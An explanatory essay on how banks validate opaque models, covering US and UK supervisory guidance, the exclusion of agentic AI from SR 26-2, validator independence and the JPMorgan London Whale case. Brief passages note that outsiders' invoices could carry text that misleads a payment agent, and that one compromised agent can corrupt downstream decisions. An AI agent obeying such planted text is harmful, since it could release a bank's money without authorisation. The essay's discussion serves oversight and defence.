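# How banks review opaque models, and what that suggests for reviewing frontier AI

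## Models in banks and the rules for reviewing them

Model risk management is how banks check the models they use to lend money, stop fraud and limit trading losses. In this field, a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The central activity is validation, in which a validator who did not build the model assesses whether it works as intended and what its limits are.

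Supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks, have issued guidance on reviewing models for more than 25 years. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), oversees national banks in the United States. In *Model Validation* (2000), the OCC reported that its staff had seen several banks suffer serious harm because decision makers relied on erroneous price or exposure estimates, or read too much into a model's results. It added that in many more cases, banks had escaped large losses only by luck.

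Most models of that period were simple enough for a reviewer to rebuild from scratch with little effort. Many of today's models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is also opaque. Anyone who wants independent review inside the companies that build it can therefore learn from how banks have reviewed opaque models, including when the review failed.

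### What the models do and who checks them

A credit model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, to estimate the probability of default. This is the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a set period, often a year. A bank might lend to anyone whose probability is below 5% and charge more interest the higher it is, so the estimate determines both whether the applicant gets the loan and what it costs.

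A fraud model takes in details of a payment, such as the amount, the merchant, the country, and the time since the card was last used. It outputs a score, and the bank blocks payments that score above a threshold. Banks use similar but slower systems to look for money laundering. These flag unusual activity for staff to investigate, and the bank may then file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. The bank may never learn whether the customer was laundering money. US supervisors acknowledged this difficulty in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021).

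A trading-risk model takes in a desk's positions and a history of market prices. Its usual output is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. If L is the loss over one day, the 1% VaR is the amount for which

P(L > VaR) = 1%.

A desk with a 1% VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on one day in a hundred, or two to three days in a year of about 250 trading days. The bank uses the figure to limit what the desk may hold. VaR doesn't show how large the losses will be on those days, and the OCC complained in 2000 that decision makers often mistook a model's risk estimate for the worst case.

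A bank can check VaR quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines back-testing as the comparison of forecasts with actual outcomes, over a period that the developers did not use to build the model and at a frequency that matches the forecast horizon. A one-day VaR therefore allows about 250 comparisons a year, but a bank has to wait a year for its first result on a one-year probability of default, and it may never get one for a money-laundering alert.

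Banks divide the work on all these models among what they call the three lines. The first line builds and uses a model, the second independently reviews it, and the third is internal audit. For the VaR model, analysts build it, the trading desk works within its figures, and a separate validation team tests it. The auditors check whether the validation team did its job and whether the bank followed its own policies, but they do not test the model again. The current US text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps this division of work without using the term "three lines".

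### Ten variables against thousands of splits

The traditional credit model is a scorecard. Take one with ten variables, where every answer on the application earns a fixed number of points and the bank adds them up. A typical scale (the numbers here are only an illustration) might give a score of 600 to applicants of whom 30 repay for every one who defaults, and double those odds with every further 20 points:

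odds of repayment = 30 × 2^((score − 600) / 20).

An applicant with 640 points has odds of 120 to 1, which is a probability of default of 1/121, or about 0.8%. If a missed payment in the past year lowers the score by 40 points, the same applicant with one missed payment would have 600 points and a probability of default of 1/31, or about 3.2%. A validator can read all this off the card. The penalty is 40 points for every applicant, and the validator can ask whether that is reasonable, whether the data support it, and whether it makes sense alongside the nine other variables.

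A boosted-tree model also estimates the probability that an applicant will default, but it uses many small decision trees. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no splits, such as "is income below $40,000?". The training software builds one tree, then builds another to correct the first one's errors, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. A model with 500 trees of 15 splits each contains 7,500 splits. Each tree gives the applicant a number, and the sum of the 500 numbers determines the probability of default.

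The penalty for a missed payment in this model depends on the rest of the application, because the splits on missed payments sit above and below splits on income, debt and length of credit history. The penalty may be heavy for one applicant and close to nothing for another whose form looks much the same. The validator can print out all 7,500 splits and examine any of them, but nobody can keep them all in mind and work out how they will combine for the next applicant. This flexibility is also why banks want such models, since a missed payment does not indicate the same risk for every borrower.

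The older review methods are much less effective here. For simple models, the OCC recommended in 2000 that someone independently build an identical model and check whether the results matched. Where that cost too much, a professional could proofread the code line by line. Both methods still catch programming errors, but the software derived the 7,500 splits from past loans; no programmer wrote them. A validator who repeats the training with the same data and settings will get much the same splits, including any that reflect accidental patterns in the data. Agreement between the two versions therefore shows that the software ran correctly, but not that the model makes sense.

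Neural networks are even harder to interpret. Treliant's *Machine Learning and AI*, a consultancy's commentary on the UK rules, contrasts traditional models, whose parameters have business meanings, with neural networks, which have millions of weights that nobody can easily relate to an input or an output.

### Complexity and secrecy

A model can also be opaque because its owner won't disclose how it works. Suppose a vendor sells a bank the ten-variable scorecard above but keeps the points secret. Any validator who saw the points could understand the model in an afternoon, but the bank sees only the applications that go in and the scores that come out. By contrast, when the bank has built a boosted-tree model itself, the validator can see every split and all the training data and can question the developers, but still can't follow the model.

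The two conditions call for different remedies. A bank can overcome secrecy, at least in part, by demanding documents and test results before it signs, or by buying from someone else. A contract can't make 7,500 splits understandable, so the validator has to rely on experiments with the model. A purchased fraud model built on machine learning has both conditions, and the validator would still need those experiments even if the vendor disclosed everything.

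Supervisors have long been firm, though not very specific, about how banks should handle vendors' secrecy. In 2000 the OCC described vendor models as a trade of transparency for convenience. It also rejected the argument that a widely sold model has "met the market test" and needs no validation, because banks that did validate vendor models often found material processing errors. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methodology. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its output with actual results. The guidance leaves the bank to work out how a validator should judge a model's design without seeing the method. In the 2021 statement, the Federal Reserve had also advised banks to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model becomes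 unavailable or unreliable.

### The guidance from 2000 to 2026

The OCC issued a bulletin on credit scoring in 1997. On 30 May 2000 it set out general principles for model validation in Bulletin OCC 2000-16, the source of several points above. It asked banks for three procedures: independent review of a model's logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of its predictions with later events. It wanted banks to apply these, as circumstances required, to a model's inputs, its processing and the reports that reach managers. It also wanted independent review of every later change, because a small change to an assumption about interest-rate volatility can make a bank's exposure look smaller or hide a trading loss.

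On 4 April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance that defined the field. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 11-7, and the OCC as the bulletin *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), which replaced OCC 2000-16. Validation remained central, and the agencies added model development and use, governance and controls. They also introduced "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve expected banks to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

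By 2021 banks were asking how far the SR 11-7 guidance applied to their systems for detecting money laundering. On 9 April that year, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies issued a statement that added no duties and, if anything, loosened the ones banks thought they had. They reminded banks that SR 11-7 did not have the force of law. They let each bank decide whether a given system was a model, and said that a simple report listing cash transactions above a set value probably was not. They also accepted that a bank might choose to receive more alerts in order to miss fewer suspicious payments.

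Britain's main text is SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since 17 May 2024. The Authority, part of the Bank of England, addresses it to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. SS1/23 goes further than SR 11-7 by counting methods with qualitative output as models and by making a named senior manager answerable for the whole framework. The Authority also expects independent review of post-model adjustments, the corrections that banks apply to the output of a model with known flaws. It expects higher risk from models that are difficult to explain in non-technical terms, or whose output is difficult to anticipate from the input. Under the Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), the same banks now also assess their management of stress-test models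 against SS1/23.

On 17 April 2026 the three US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. They also withdrew the 2021 statement, and the OCC rescinded its 1997 bulletin and its examiners' handbook on the subject. Most of the changes narrow or loosen the guidance. The definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Review timing now depends on the model instead of being yearly. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is expressly non-binding and excludes generative AI, for which the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework in November.

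SR 26-2 still divides validation into three parts. The review of conceptual soundness checks whether a model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. Outcomes analysis, which includes back-testing, compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model in use still performs well when customers, products and markets change. For the credit model, a validator would ask why missed payments count the way they do, compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and then monitor whether applicants during a recession still resemble those in the training data.

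Opacity mainly makes it harder to review a model's conceptual soundness, because the other two parts of the review need only the model's inputs and outputs and some knowledge of events. Where reviewing the theory is impractical, the Federal Reserve suggests interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, or benchmarking against other models. How well these substitutes work matters because a bank that relies on outcomes alone may not learn that a credit model is bad until loans have gone unpaid.

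### What older models can teach

Banks learned much of what they know about review from statistical models that involved no machine learning. Introducing a workshop on validation, the OCC (2006) said that banks had already relied for some time on automated statistical models to judge borrowers. Many VaR models, too, are formulas that a trained person can read. Readers may fairly ask what such cases can show about models that nobody can read.

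Bank practice shows a good deal about the parts of review that do not depend on reading the model. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve attributed model risk mainly to errors in the model and to people misusing it or misunderstanding its limits. People can misuse even a perfectly legible model. A back-test of VaR counts the days on which losses exceeded the estimate, and it works the same way whether a formula or a neural network produced the figure. The executives who acted on VaR figures usually did not read the formulas either. They relied on a validator's judgment and on the validator's power to enforce it, as they would with an opaque model.

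Failures in reviewing readable models are therefore better evidence about how review of opaque models will go than successes are. If a bank ignored its validators or explained away a bad back-test when everyone concerned could inspect the formula, there is little reason to expect better behaviour when nobody can. But the fact that a validator caught an error by reading a formula is no evidence that anyone would have found the same error among 7,500 splits.

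## Deciding which systems need review, and how much

Before a bank can test a model, it has to know the model exists and decide how much review it needs. Banks track their models in a model inventory, a central list of those in use or in development. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve describes such a list as common industry practice and says an effective one holds enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. It leaves the exact contents to the bank. An entry might give the model's owner, its purpose, its data sources, the other models that use its output, and the result of the last validation. A system missing from the list will probably miss every later check, because nobody will know to review it.

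### What counts as a model

In 2011, SR 11-7 defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method, system or approach that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Read literally, the definition covered much ordinary office work, such as a spreadsheet that projects next year's branch costs by adding 3% to this year's.

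The Federal Reserve's 2026 definition keeps much of the wording but drops the word "mathematical". It covers only "complex" methods, which spares validators the trivial work of reviewing simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no theory behind them. For example, a program that rejects any payment without an account number needs ordinary software testing, but it has no theory for a validator to assess.

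The borderline cases are harder, partly because the agencies don't define "complex". A bank should count the ten-variable scorecard as a model, because statisticians derived its points from past loans and a footnote applies the guidance's principles to "traditional statistical and quantitative models". But anyone can apply the scorecard by adding up points, and a bank that wanted to leave it out could argue that ten variables are not complex.

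Fixed rules raise a similar problem. Suppose a bank holds every customer's first foreign payment above $5,000. The rule is outside the definition if a manager chose $5,000 because it was a round number, but arguably inside if an analyst chose it from a statistical study of past fraud, because the design then has theory behind it. The software is the same in both cases. Calculations done in spreadsheets can also count as models. The VaR model that JPMorgan's staff once ran through a series of spreadsheets would meet either definition.

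### Ranking what is on the list

SR 26-2 sets out the considerations for ranking models but gives no scores or formula. Three hypothetical systems at one bank show how the ranking works.

The first is a boosted-tree model that estimates the chance of default on each loan in a $40 billion mortgage book. The bank uses it to price loans and set reserves. The second is a neural network that chooses which customers get a letter about a savings account, in campaigns that cost $3 million a year. The third is an agent, meaning a system that can take actions as well as produce text. It runs on a language model, and it reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and releases about 400 payments a day of up to $250,000 each.

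The ranking begins with inherent risk, which comes from the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. The mortgage model has thousands of splits, and its training data may come mostly from years of rising house prices. The marketing network is more complex. The agent probably has the highest inherent risk, because the bank did not train its language model and outsiders write the invoices. Those invoices may contain text that misleads the agent.

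Next comes exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the output. A bank can measure it, for example by the size of the portfolio. Suppose the mortgage model predicts that 0.8% of the book will default in a year, the true figure is 1.2%, and the bank loses a quarter of the value of each defaulted loan:

predicted loss = $40 billion × 0.8% × 25% = $80 million

actual loss = $40 billion × 1.2% × 25% = $120 million.

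An error of less than half a percentage point has hidden $40 million a year in losses. If the marketing network is worthless, the bank wastes the $3 million it spends on letters and misses some new business. The agent could release up to $100 million in a day (400 × $250,000).

Assessing a model's purpose takes judgement. The Federal Reserve generally considers models riskier when banks use them to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. The mortgage model clearly meets this test and the marketing network does not. The test fits the agent poorly, because the agent pays bills and does not measure anything. The guidance was written for models that inform decisions, whereas the agent carries them out.

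Exposure and purpose together determine materiality, and a high rating on either can be enough to make a system material. The mortgage model is material on both counts and the agent on exposure alone. If the bank deems the marketing network immaterial, it can simply record it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material, such as loan officers using its scores to decide who hears about mortgages. The network is more complex than the mortgage model but gets much less review, because the bank considers inherent risk only in the context of materiality. The Federal Reserve also warns that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it.

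The last step is to look at the models together. Suppose the mortgage model, a reserves model and a model that limits home-equity loans each have a 1-in-20 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 years (20 × 20 × 20). But if all three fail whenever house prices drop by more than 10%, which happens one year in 20, they will fail together that often. Three validators working separately could each find the risk tolerable, so someone has to search the inventory for shared data, assumptions and methods. That is possible only if the entries record them.

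### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

By this ranking, the payment agent deserves some of the closest review in the bank, but SR 26-2 does not apply to it. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve told banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to guide controls on anything SR 26-2 does not cover. The UK definition includes methods with qualitative output, so it gives banks less room to exclude such systems.

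Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed the narrow scope on 1 May 2026, saying she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI (Law360, *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*). In April the OCC had said that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI. The law firm Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance was coming (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026).

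Supervisors still looked at these systems. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The Treasury had already issued an AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial firms in February. Kuehner-Hebert's *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (2026) describes them as the first two of six planned resources. A bank deciding what to do about its payment agent could consult these materials, but SR 26-2 itself still offered no standard for validating the agent.

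### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for examiners who look at how banks use AI. Its title uses the US government's new term for AI. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Agencies now have to use the new term, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The OCC uses the term for the technologies that an existing statute defines as AI, plus their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The statutory definition helps in deciding which systems to list for review, but the added phrase does not.

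The OCC suggests classifying a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank hands over, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. SR 26-2 would probably cover neither, since the first may be plain rule-based software and the second is generative AI.

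Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors, including whether anyone can reverse a decision, what permissions the system has and which other systems depend on it. Banks may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. Applied to the three invented systems, the main factors give this picture:

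| System | If it fails | Power to act | Human oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgage default model | Mispriced loans and low reserves, for months or years | None; the bank applies its estimates | Credit staff can question a decision |
| Marketing network | Wasted letters | Chooses who gets a letter | Staff approve each campaign |
| Payment agent | Money leaves the bank and may be hard to recover | Releases payments | None, unless the bank adds it |

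The agent now ranks at or near the top because of what it can do, so the bank no longer has to settle the awkward question of its purpose. The bank can also lower the risk without changing the language model, by reducing the payment limit or requiring human approval.

The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. Approving 400 payments a day at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours of staff time, so a bank might require approval only above $50,000 and have someone monitor the rest. As Morrison Foerster note, that person needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, and they have neither for a payment they see only after the money has gone.

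The OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI, and the framework sets no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A validator who wants to delay the payment agent can cite the framework as a sign of what examiners may ask, but not as a requirement.

### Was the exclusion right?

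People who defend the exclusion argue that the old standard did not fit. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that SR 11-7 suited deterministic statistical models, which always give the same output for the same input, and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. This argument has some merit. A validator can compare a mortgage model's estimates with later defaults, but an agent that drafts emails makes no estimates to check. It may also answer the same question differently the next day, and its vendor may update it after validation. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article by Stanley (2026), interprets the agencies as signalling that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance, but adds that banks must still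 confront the risks.

The industry had also asked for clearer regulation. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, told the White House's science office that a lack of regulatory clarity was creating barriers. Leaving AI out of the guidance removed a poorly fitting standard, but it doesn't seem to have made anything clearer.

Critics reply that the least understood systems have lost the only review standard banks knew. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) complains that the new rulebook "no longer covers what banks actually do", since banks are using AI in lending and trading. The American Banker article accepts the removal of a framework that did not fit but objects to the lack of a replacement. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys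 general also want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Harker is less worried, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools they can use on these systems.

The critics have the stronger argument, at least on listing and ranking. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because it is novel and fast-changing, but those traits would seem to call for closer review. Under the agencies' own scheme, complexity and a larger number of critical assumptions raise a model's inherent risk. The misfit that defenders describe is mostly with validation methods, and a bank needs none of those to record that an agent exists, who owns it and how much money it can move. The agencies could have kept the listing and ranking duties for these systems while leaving open how to test them. The OCC's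 framework partly does this, but it came more than six months later and is addressed to examiners.

### How systems stay off the list

Review takes time, and the team that describes a system for the inventory may also be the team waiting to launch it. A lending team could copy the 7,500 splits of a boosted-tree model into a rules engine that makes the same decisions, then register it as rule-based software. SR 26-2 does not allow this, because the design is still based on statistical theory, but only someone who knows where the rules came from would notice.

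The exclusion of agentic AI allows a newer version of the same trick. The team puts an agent in front of the credit model to collect documents and pass on the result, then calls the whole system agentic. On any sensible reading, the credit model is still in scope, and the inventory should list it separately.

Splitting a system can take it outside the definition of a model, as when a team spreads a calculation over several spreadsheets until each contains only simple arithmetic. Splitting can also lower a system's ranking. Suppose a bank reserves its most thorough validation for models that cover more than $10 billion of loans. If a team replaces its $40 billion mortgage model with eight regional versions covering $5 billion each, all eight fall below the threshold, even though they share code and data and will share most of their errors. The aggregate step in SR 26-2 should catch this if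 the inventory shows what the versions have in common.

When a bank uses agents, a process may be split among several of them from the start. The American Banker article points out that under SR 11-7 each model had a named owner and an independent validator, whereas agents work in networks where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. The article cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. It does not describe the test, so the number doesn't help a bank much in judging its own systems. Still, a bank that ranks each agent separately could easily rate an invoice reader as harmless even though a second agent pays whatever the first one approves.

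Other systems never reach the inventory because nobody responsible for it has heard of them. The American Banker article mentions browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer versions of AI tools, and notes that a policy against unapproved tools is no evidence that staff follow it. The article gives no case of a bank harmed this way, but it is easy to see how one could be. An analyst could paste a customer's file into a chatbot and copy the suggested credit limit into the approval form. The chatbot would then have influenced a lending decision without being in the inventory.

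A bank can search for unlisted systems by what they can do. For example, it can list every account in its payment system that has permission to release money, then find out which person or program uses each one. That would identify the payment agent whatever its owners called it. Network records could similarly reveal chatbot use on the bank's own computers, but not on an analyst's private phone.

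## Giving reviewers the independence and power to stop a model

Once a model is on the inventory, a validator may examine it and conclude that the bank should not use it. By then the developers may have spent a year on it, and a lending or trading desk is probably waiting to use it. Whether the bank drops the model depends on whom the validator reports to, who sets the validator's pay, and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

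### What effective challenge requires

The Federal Reserve wrote in SR 11-7 that effective challenge, the kind of review that can get a model changed, depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of mortgages sold has a poor incentive to reject a mortgage model. One who has never worked with boosted trees lacks the competence to judge a model built with them. If a validator finds a serious flaw but the head of lending can launch the model anyway, the validator lacks influence and the review hasn't made the bank any safer.

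The Federal Reserve generally wanted validators to have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. To make use of the developers' knowledge, it let developers and users do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party reviewed that work critically and did further checks. For a mortgage model, the developers might test it on older loans, and the validator might check how they chose those loans and then test the model on others.

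SR 26-2 keeps the term and most of its meaning. The Federal Reserve now lists expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The definition no longer includes incentives, but a passage on conflicts of interest warns that development and validation groups may have misaligned incentives.

The more important change is a sentence about structure. The 2026 text says the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 letter did not insist on a separate department either, but it said quality showed in both critical review by objective, knowledgeable people and the actions taken on the issues they raised. The new sentence doesn't mention action. A bank could read "effectiveness" as including it, or could take the sentence to be about how thorough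 the validator's report is.

The sentence clearly helps a bank where only two people understand the models. They can review each other's work, and no examiner should object merely because they share a manager. It is less clear how the sentence helps a large bank, where the usual worry is that a competent review will have no effect.

### Reporting lines, pay and vetoes

Neither version of the guidance prescribes how to give validators independence and influence, so each bank has to make some choices of its own.

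The first is the reporting line. If the validators of a mortgage model report to the head of lending, they will hear about the model early and sit near the people who know it best, but they will also depend on someone who wants to launch it. If they report to the chief risk officer, the head of lending has less power over them, but developers may find it easier to leave them out of meetings and delay sending them documents.

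The way validators are paid can undermine their independence even when they have a good reporting line. If they share in the lending division's bonus pool, a validator who insists on a six-month delay that costs the division $10 million in profit also loses money personally. Paying validators from a separate pool solves that problem, but a validator who hopes to move to a better-paid job on the development team still has a reason to please that team. Paying validators for each flaw they find would create the opposite bias and fill reports with trivial findings.

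The bank must also decide whether validators can veto a model, keeping it out of use until they approve it, or only advise the business, which then decides for itself. A practical middle course is to let validators approve a model with conditions, such as a cap of $1 billion in new loans until a year of results is available.

The argument for letting validators veto a model is that the people who want it will nearly always find a reason to proceed. But validators with a veto may reject too many models. They can expect blame if they approve a model that fails, but nobody will know how much the bank would have earned from a good model they blocked. They may also know little about what the bank loses by keeping the old model, which could be worse than the new one.

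If the head of lending can overrule the validators' veto, the validators are in effect only giving advice. The bank can make overruling harder by reserving it for the chief risk officer, requiring written reasons and setting a date when each override expires. SR 26-2 recommends clear responsibilities but leaves the bank to assign them.

Validation generally comes before first use, but the Federal Reserve's guidance also accepts that "an urgent business need" may require a bank to use a model sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance doesn't say who decides that a need is urgent. At JPMorgan Chase in 2012, the need was urgent because a trading portfolio had exceeded its risk limit.

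### A model built to give a lower number

JPMorgan provided the first large test of the 2011 guidance. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 25 interviews. Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, described the report's lessons about models in a letter to the bank regulators on behalf of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2012). The letter is dated 2012 but describes a hearing held in March 2013, so the year must be a misprint.

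At the end of 2011 JPMorgan held about $400 billion more in deposits than it had lent out. Its Chief Investment Office managed most of this money and kept it mainly in safe bonds. The office also ran a Synthetic Credit Portfolio made up of credit default swaps and similar contracts. In a credit default swap, which works much like insurance, one party pays regular premiums and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. The bank said the portfolio was meant to offset some of the credit risk it faced as a lender (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*).

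The office managed its daily risk using a 5% VaR, the loss it should exceed on one day in 20. In early summer 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the portfolio, asked an analyst named Patrick Hagan to build new VaR models that would produce lower figures. Several people in the office, including its head, Ina Drew, believed the existing model overstated the office's risk, partly because no daily loss had exceeded the model's estimate in the previous year. In October Martin-Artajo asked for another model to use in daily risk management and public filings. Hagan later told investigators he had worked under pressure and finished it in two months.

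In December, the office gained another reason to want lower VaR figures. Senior management told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier positions more weight and determines how much capital a bank must hold. VaR was one of the inputs to that total. The traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio to make the reduction would cost between $400 million and $516 million, and Drew asked whether they could avoid a "fire sale".

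On 22 December Martin-Artajo sent Drew a plan that, Levin reports, would have cut risk-weighted assets by an estimated $7 billion through changes to three models and by only $2 billion through changes to the portfolio's holdings. In a January presentation, Bruno Iksil, the portfolio's senior trader, put its risk-weighted assets at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard model and $20.9 billion under the office's own unfinished model. Hagan had supplied the lower figure but told investigators that it was "not realistic", because the bank's central quantitative group might well reject his changes.

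The bank's developers had a target of lower VaR before they had a method, and the validators needed to know that. In his own description of the model, Hagan called it "conservative" and left out the aim of reducing VaR. Wanting a lower figure does not prove bad faith, and a model that overstates risk has real costs. The bank later said it had developed the new model to comply with new capital rules.

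### Approval during a breach

In January 2012 the portfolio's growing risk pushed the office over its VaR limit for four days in a row and also pushed the entire bank over its own limit. (Levin's letter misprints the year as 2013; Zeissler and colleagues give it correctly.) A trading desk that exceeds its limit is supposed to reduce its holdings. Instead, the bank temporarily raised the limit, and the office pressed for approval of Hagan's model.

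On 20 January Irvin Goldman, the office's new chief risk officer, told the bank's chief risk officer that the new model would reduce VaR on the credit derivatives by 44% and put the office well under its limits. JPMorgan's validators, the Model Review Group, approved the model even though they still had questions about how it worked and how the office would implement it. It took effect on 30 January, and the portfolio's VaR fell by 50% that day, although the traders still held the same positions.

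The bank did not lower the limit to match the new model, which mattered as much as the fall in VaR. Suppose the limit is $100 million and a portfolio has a VaR of $110 million. If a new model halves the VaR to $55 million, the desk moves from $10 million over the limit to $45 million under it, and can add about 80% more of the same positions (100/55 = 1.82) before it reaches the limit.

JPMorgan's traders used the room the new model gave them to expand their portfolio. They were buying protection against defaults by riskier companies and paying for part of it by selling protection on safer ones. By the end of March the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in notional value, which is the total amount insured and far more than either side expects to pay. The larger portfolio would have broken both limits under the old model but broke neither under the new one.

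### The warning that someone called garbage

The office had a second warning from a different model, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, at a 99% confidence level. The bank's Quantitative Research group had built it, and the bank used it to calculate capital, not to manage day-to-day risk. At the end of February, its estimate for the Chief Investment Office was $6.3 billion, up more than 300% in less than seven weeks.

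Peter Weiland, whom the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013) lists as the office's former head of market risk, dismissed the result as "garbage" in an email on 2 March. Five days later the head of Quantitative Research defended it, explaining that a much larger estimate was to be expected because the office had added $33 billion of credit derivatives in those seven weeks. Martin-Artajo then proposed doing to this model what the office had already done to VaR. Hagan began a revision, though it isn't clear how much of it the bank adopted.

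Weiland later testified that the $6.3 billion estimate had turned out to be accurate. The estimate was a good warning, and Levin argues that acting on it would have prevented the disastrous purchases in the second half of March. But its close match with the final loss of at least $6.2 billion is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it looks, because the estimate was for a severe year and for the portfolio as it stood in February. The actual loss came from a larger portfolio in a fairly calm credit market, and it grew partly because other traders knew what JPMorgan had to sell. The office should have investigated such a jump even if the true figure had been $2 billion.

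It treated other warnings much the same way. From January to April 2012, the portfolio breached the office's five risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times. It exceeded one limit, on losses from small rises in credit spreads, for 71 trading days in a row. When Goldman told Drew about that breach in February, she replied that she did not remember the limit and thought it was outdated.

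Drew stopped the trading on 23 March, the day after the portfolio broke a limit on losses from a 10% widening of credit spreads. Zeissler and colleagues describe this as the only limit that the office's management heeded. By then the positions were too large to sell quickly. In May the bank replaced the new VaR model with the old one. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the bank restated the office's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

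The losses had passed $6.2 billion by December. On 14 January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued consent orders, under which a bank agrees to make specified corrections. JPMorgan Chase told investors that many of the required actions matched its own reviews' recommendations. That autumn it agreed to pay about $1.02 billion in penalties to five American and British authorities.

### What the OCC found in the Model Review Group

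The OCC, which had missed the change of VaR model when it happened, examined the bank's model approvals in the second half of 2012. Levin quotes at length from two letters the OCC sent JPMorgan on 14 August and 6 November. They show that the hurried approval in January was not the only lapse.

The OCC found JPMorgan using 40 VaR models that the bank's Model Review Group had disapproved, although its risk models were supposed to have the group's approval. The bank also used one of the Chief Investment Office's VaR models for several years without approval. The group had not finished reviewing that model because the developers had not supplied the documents it requested, and it did not escalate the matter to senior management.

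The group had also approved some models after identifying significant deficiencies in them, which the OCC took as a sign of "a lack of stature" within the firm. The OCC concluded that the group could not provide effective challenge "as required by regulatory guidance" and was not fully aware of how the bank implemented and used its VaR models. Many of the developers lacked adequate technical skills. The OCC made the bank recalculate its risk-weighted assets, which went up.

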